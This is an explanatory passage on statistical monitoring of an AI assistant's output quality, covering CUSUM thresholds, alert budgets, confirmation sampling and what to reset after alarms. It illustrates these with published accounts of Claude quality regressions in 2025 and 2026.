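Alert precision is the share of alerts that point to a real change. Suppose 5 of the company's 1,000 streams change in a month and the monitor catches four of them (80%). If each unchanged stream has a 1% chance of a false alarm that month, the other 995 produce about ten false alarms. The engineers get about 14 alerts, for a precision of about 29%. Cutting the monthly false alarm rate to 0.1% leaves four real alerts and about one false one, which raises precision to about 80%.

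The company can also work backwards from the time its engineers have:

1. An investigation takes four hours and the team can spare 20 hours a month, so it can handle five alerts.
2. Four of these should be real, which leaves room for one false alarm.
3. One false alarm a month across about 1,000 streams means an ARL of 1,000 months, or 30,000 days, for each stream.
4. A CUSUM chart with daily updates guarantees this ARL with a likelihood-ratio threshold of 30,000.
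5. In the billing stream, a rise in refusals from 2% to 3% supplies 2.2 nats of evidence a day. The logarithm of 30,000 is 10.3, so the delay is about 4.7 days.

E-d-Bonferroni gives the same threshold with a budget of one false report in 30 days. The next table repeats the calculation for other budgets, assuming that every stream is like the billing stream and that the monitor always catches four real changes.

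| False alarms per month | Alert precision | Threshold | Delay for a rise to 3% | Delay for a rise to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 300 | 2.6 days | 10 days |
| 10 | 29% | 3,000 | 3.6 days | 14 days |
| 1 | 80% | 30,000 | 4.7 days | 17 days |
| 0.1 | 98% | 300,000 | 5.7 days | 21 days |

Reducing false alarms from ten a month to one delays detection of the larger rise by only a day, which seems well worth it. The added delay is longer in a small segment such as the Portuguese one, where, with 100 responses a day, detection takes 47 days instead of 36. A stricter threshold may also catch fewer changes before the month ends, but if it caught three instead of four, the precision would still be 75%.

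Precision also depends on how often streams change, which the company can't control. If only one stream changes in a typical month, one false alarm a month gives a precision of 44% instead of 80%. The number of alerts also varies from month to month. A team that expects five a month will get nine or more in about 7% of months even if alerts arrive independently, and in practice they come in clusters. The budget therefore needs some slack.

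To check the result, engineers should record whether each alert was real. One month is far too short to judge precision, because four real alerts out of five are consistent with a true precision from 28% to 99%. After a year, 48 real alerts out of 60 would narrow the range to between 68% and 89%.

### Spending more of the budget on serious harms

With equal thresholds, a change in the assistant's tone gets the same priority as a change in its answers about drug overdoses. Suppose the company considers 20 of its 1,000 streams critical and allots them half of its budget of one false alarm per month. Each critical stream then needs an ARL of only 1,200 days, so the delay in detecting a rise from 2% to 3% drops from 4.7 days to 3.2. The other 980 streams share the remaining half, so their delay grows to 5.0 days, and the total number of false alarms stays the same.

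The critical alerts will have low precision. If the 20 streams change as often as the others, they will produce about one real alert and six false ones a year. Engineers can probably tolerate seven urgent alerts a year, but these should go through a separate channel because engineers may otherwise treat them like routine alerts.

Less serious alerts can go into a weekly digest. This adds 3.5 days to the delay on average, for a total of 8.5 days in this example. The digest replaces several interruptions with one planned review, though it doesn't reduce the number of false alarms. By the review, the stream will also have several more days of data, which makes a false alarm easier to recognize.

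### Confirming an alarm with new data

A second sample can remove most false alarms before they reach anyone. Suppose the company sets the threshold at 300, which produces about 100 false alarms a month. After each alarm in a stream like the billing one, software scores another 4,000 responses and notifies an engineer only if the refusal rate in that sample is significantly above 2% at the 1% level. About one false alarm a month then reaches an engineer. The second test also confirms about 95% of real rises to 3%, and those it misses can trigger another alarm later.

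If the company has stored enough unscored responses, the whole process takes about 2.6 days plus scoring time, compared with 4.7 days for a single chart with the same number of false alarms. At Li's price for a strong judge, each confirmation costs about $6. But if the company already scores every response, it has to wait four days for 4,000 new ones, which raises the total delay to 6.6 days and makes confirmation worse than simply raising the threshold.

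The second sample must use new responses, because retesting the old ones would largely repeat the same chance fluctuation. New responses won't expose a wrong baseline or a changed judge, since both samples then contain the same error, but rescoring Li's anchors can reveal a changed judge. A short-lived problem may end before the second sample begins, so for the critical streams the company should alert someone at the first alarm and run the confirmation while that person starts work.

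### What to reset after an alarm

A CUSUM chart that restarts from zero after an alarm will raise another about every 4.7 days until someone fixes the problem. One rise in refusals would then use up the whole monthly budget of alerts. One remedy is to mute the stream for a while.

The sepsis studies disagree about silencing alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend it as a way to reduce the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert and found that the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alerts suppressed later, correct ones. That seems plausible, because alerts were most common in the first two hours and 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission.

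The equivalent mistake in model monitoring would be to mute a stream for a month after a false alarm and miss the update that breaks it a week later. A safer rule depends on what the engineer finds:

- **The alarm was false.** The chart restarts from zero with the same baseline and keeps running. If the same stream raises a second false alarm within a year, its baseline is probably wrong. Among 1,000 charts that each have an ARL of 30,000 days, chance alone would produce such a pair only about once in seven years.
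- **The problem is real and still open.** Software adds further alarms to the existing ticket instead of sending new ones. A temporary chart with a baseline of 3% watches for a second problem, and it would detect a further rise to 4% in about 6.6 days.
- **Someone has fixed the problem.** The original chart restarts from zero with its old baseline. Without the restart, evidence from before the fix could trigger another alarm.
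- **The company accepts the change.** The baseline moves, but the old reference stays available, so that a series of small approvals can't hide a large drift.

### Problems that users noticed first

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of quality problems in its Claude models and products. The first three problems in the table come from *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), and the others come from a 2026 account of problems with its coding tool, Claude Code. Each duration runs from the start of the problem to its first fix, so it includes diagnosis as well as detection.

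| Problem | Time until the fix | Why the company's checks missed or allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers, from August 5, 2025 | 30 days | It affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and quality tests didn't run continuously on production servers |
| Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, from August 25 | 8 days | The tests before release didn't look for unexpected characters |
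| A compiler bug that could drop the most likely token, from August 25 | 10 days for one model, 18 for another | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time |
| Lower default reasoning effort, from March 4, 2026 | 34 days | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence, and the company accepted this in return for speed |
| Loss of earlier reasoning, from March 26 | 15 days | It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and unrelated experiments hid it |
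| An instruction to keep answers short, from April 16 | 4 days | The first set of tests found no decline, but a broader set later found a 3% drop |

In both years, user complaints played a large part in finding the problems. In *Model output quality* (2025), its status report on the earlier bugs, Anthropic thanked users for reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs. In 2026, the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026).

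Complaints are a noisy signal, though. Willison (2025) notes that complaints about models getting worse are often unfounded, and Anthropic found the first reports in March 2026 hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic also did not immediately connect a jump in complaints on August 29, 2025, to that day's routine change in how requests were spread across servers. The change had increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% two days later.

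The misrouting shows why a fault can barely change an overall average. Suppose 5% of answers normally contain an error and misrouting raises this to 15% for the requests it affects. When 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall error rate is 5.08%, and a CUSUM with a threshold of 30,000 would need about 1.5 million scored responses to detect the change. At the peak, when 16% of requests are affected, it would need about 4,200. A chart for the misconfigured servers alone would need only about 150 of their responses. The company in the running example should therefore split its traffic by server type and software version as well as by language and customer.

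Changes in a model's behavior may also reveal a problem before test scores do. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files by Stella Laurenzo, a user who found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The symptoms closely matched Anthropic's account, although that account didn't confirm every claim in the audit. A chart of how often the tool reads files before editing them might have caught this shift early. But Laurenzo examined the files after users had started to suspect a problem, so the audit doesn't show how many false alarms such a chart would raise in an ordinary month.

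Anthropic has since promised broader tests, gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before its full release. A gradual rollout can delay detection, because fewer responses come from the new version, but it limits how many users are affected in the meantime.

### When missed changes cost more than false alarms

These cases seem to support an objection to tight alert budgets. A month of bad answers can harm a company far more than a few afternoons wasted on needless investigations, so perhaps the company should accept many more false alarms.

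The billing example shows how many it should accept. Lowering the threshold by 1% adds about 1% to the number of false alarms and shortens each delay by 0.01/2.2 days. The best threshold is the one at which the cost of the extra false alarms equals the savings from the shorter delays. This gives

best number of false alarms a month = (changes per month / nats per day) × (cost of a day's delay / cost of a false alarm)

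With five changes a month and 2.2 nats a day, the first term is about 2.3. If a day's delay does as much harm as one false alarm, the company should accept about two false alarms a month, or 23 if the delay does ten times as much harm. The objection is right whenever delays are very harmful, and a budget based only on the engineers' current free time can be much too small.

But the formula holds only if someone investigates every alert properly. If the team can handle 14 alerts a month and gets 104, of which four are real, investigating 14 at random will find an average of about 0.5 real changes. The company will then catch fewer real changes than it did with a less sensitive monitor. Investigating the alerts with the strongest evidence first works better, but this amounts to raising the threshold again. A company for which delays are expensive needs more investigators or less work per alert,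 for example through automatic confirmation, before it can benefit from a lower threshold.

A lower threshold would also have done little to shorten most of Anthropic's delays. In the billing example, accepting 100 false alarms a month instead of one brings the alarm about two days sooner, while the misrouting lasted 30 days and the reduced reasoning effort lasted 34. Anthropic had already measured the effect of the lower effort and accepted it, so an earlier alarm might not have changed the decision. For the misrouting, monitoring the affected servers separately would have been more useful. The extra streams would add little delay. If the company in the billing example doubled its streams to 2,000 and doubled every threshold to keep the same number of false alarms, it would detect a rise from 2% to 3% only 0.3 days later.
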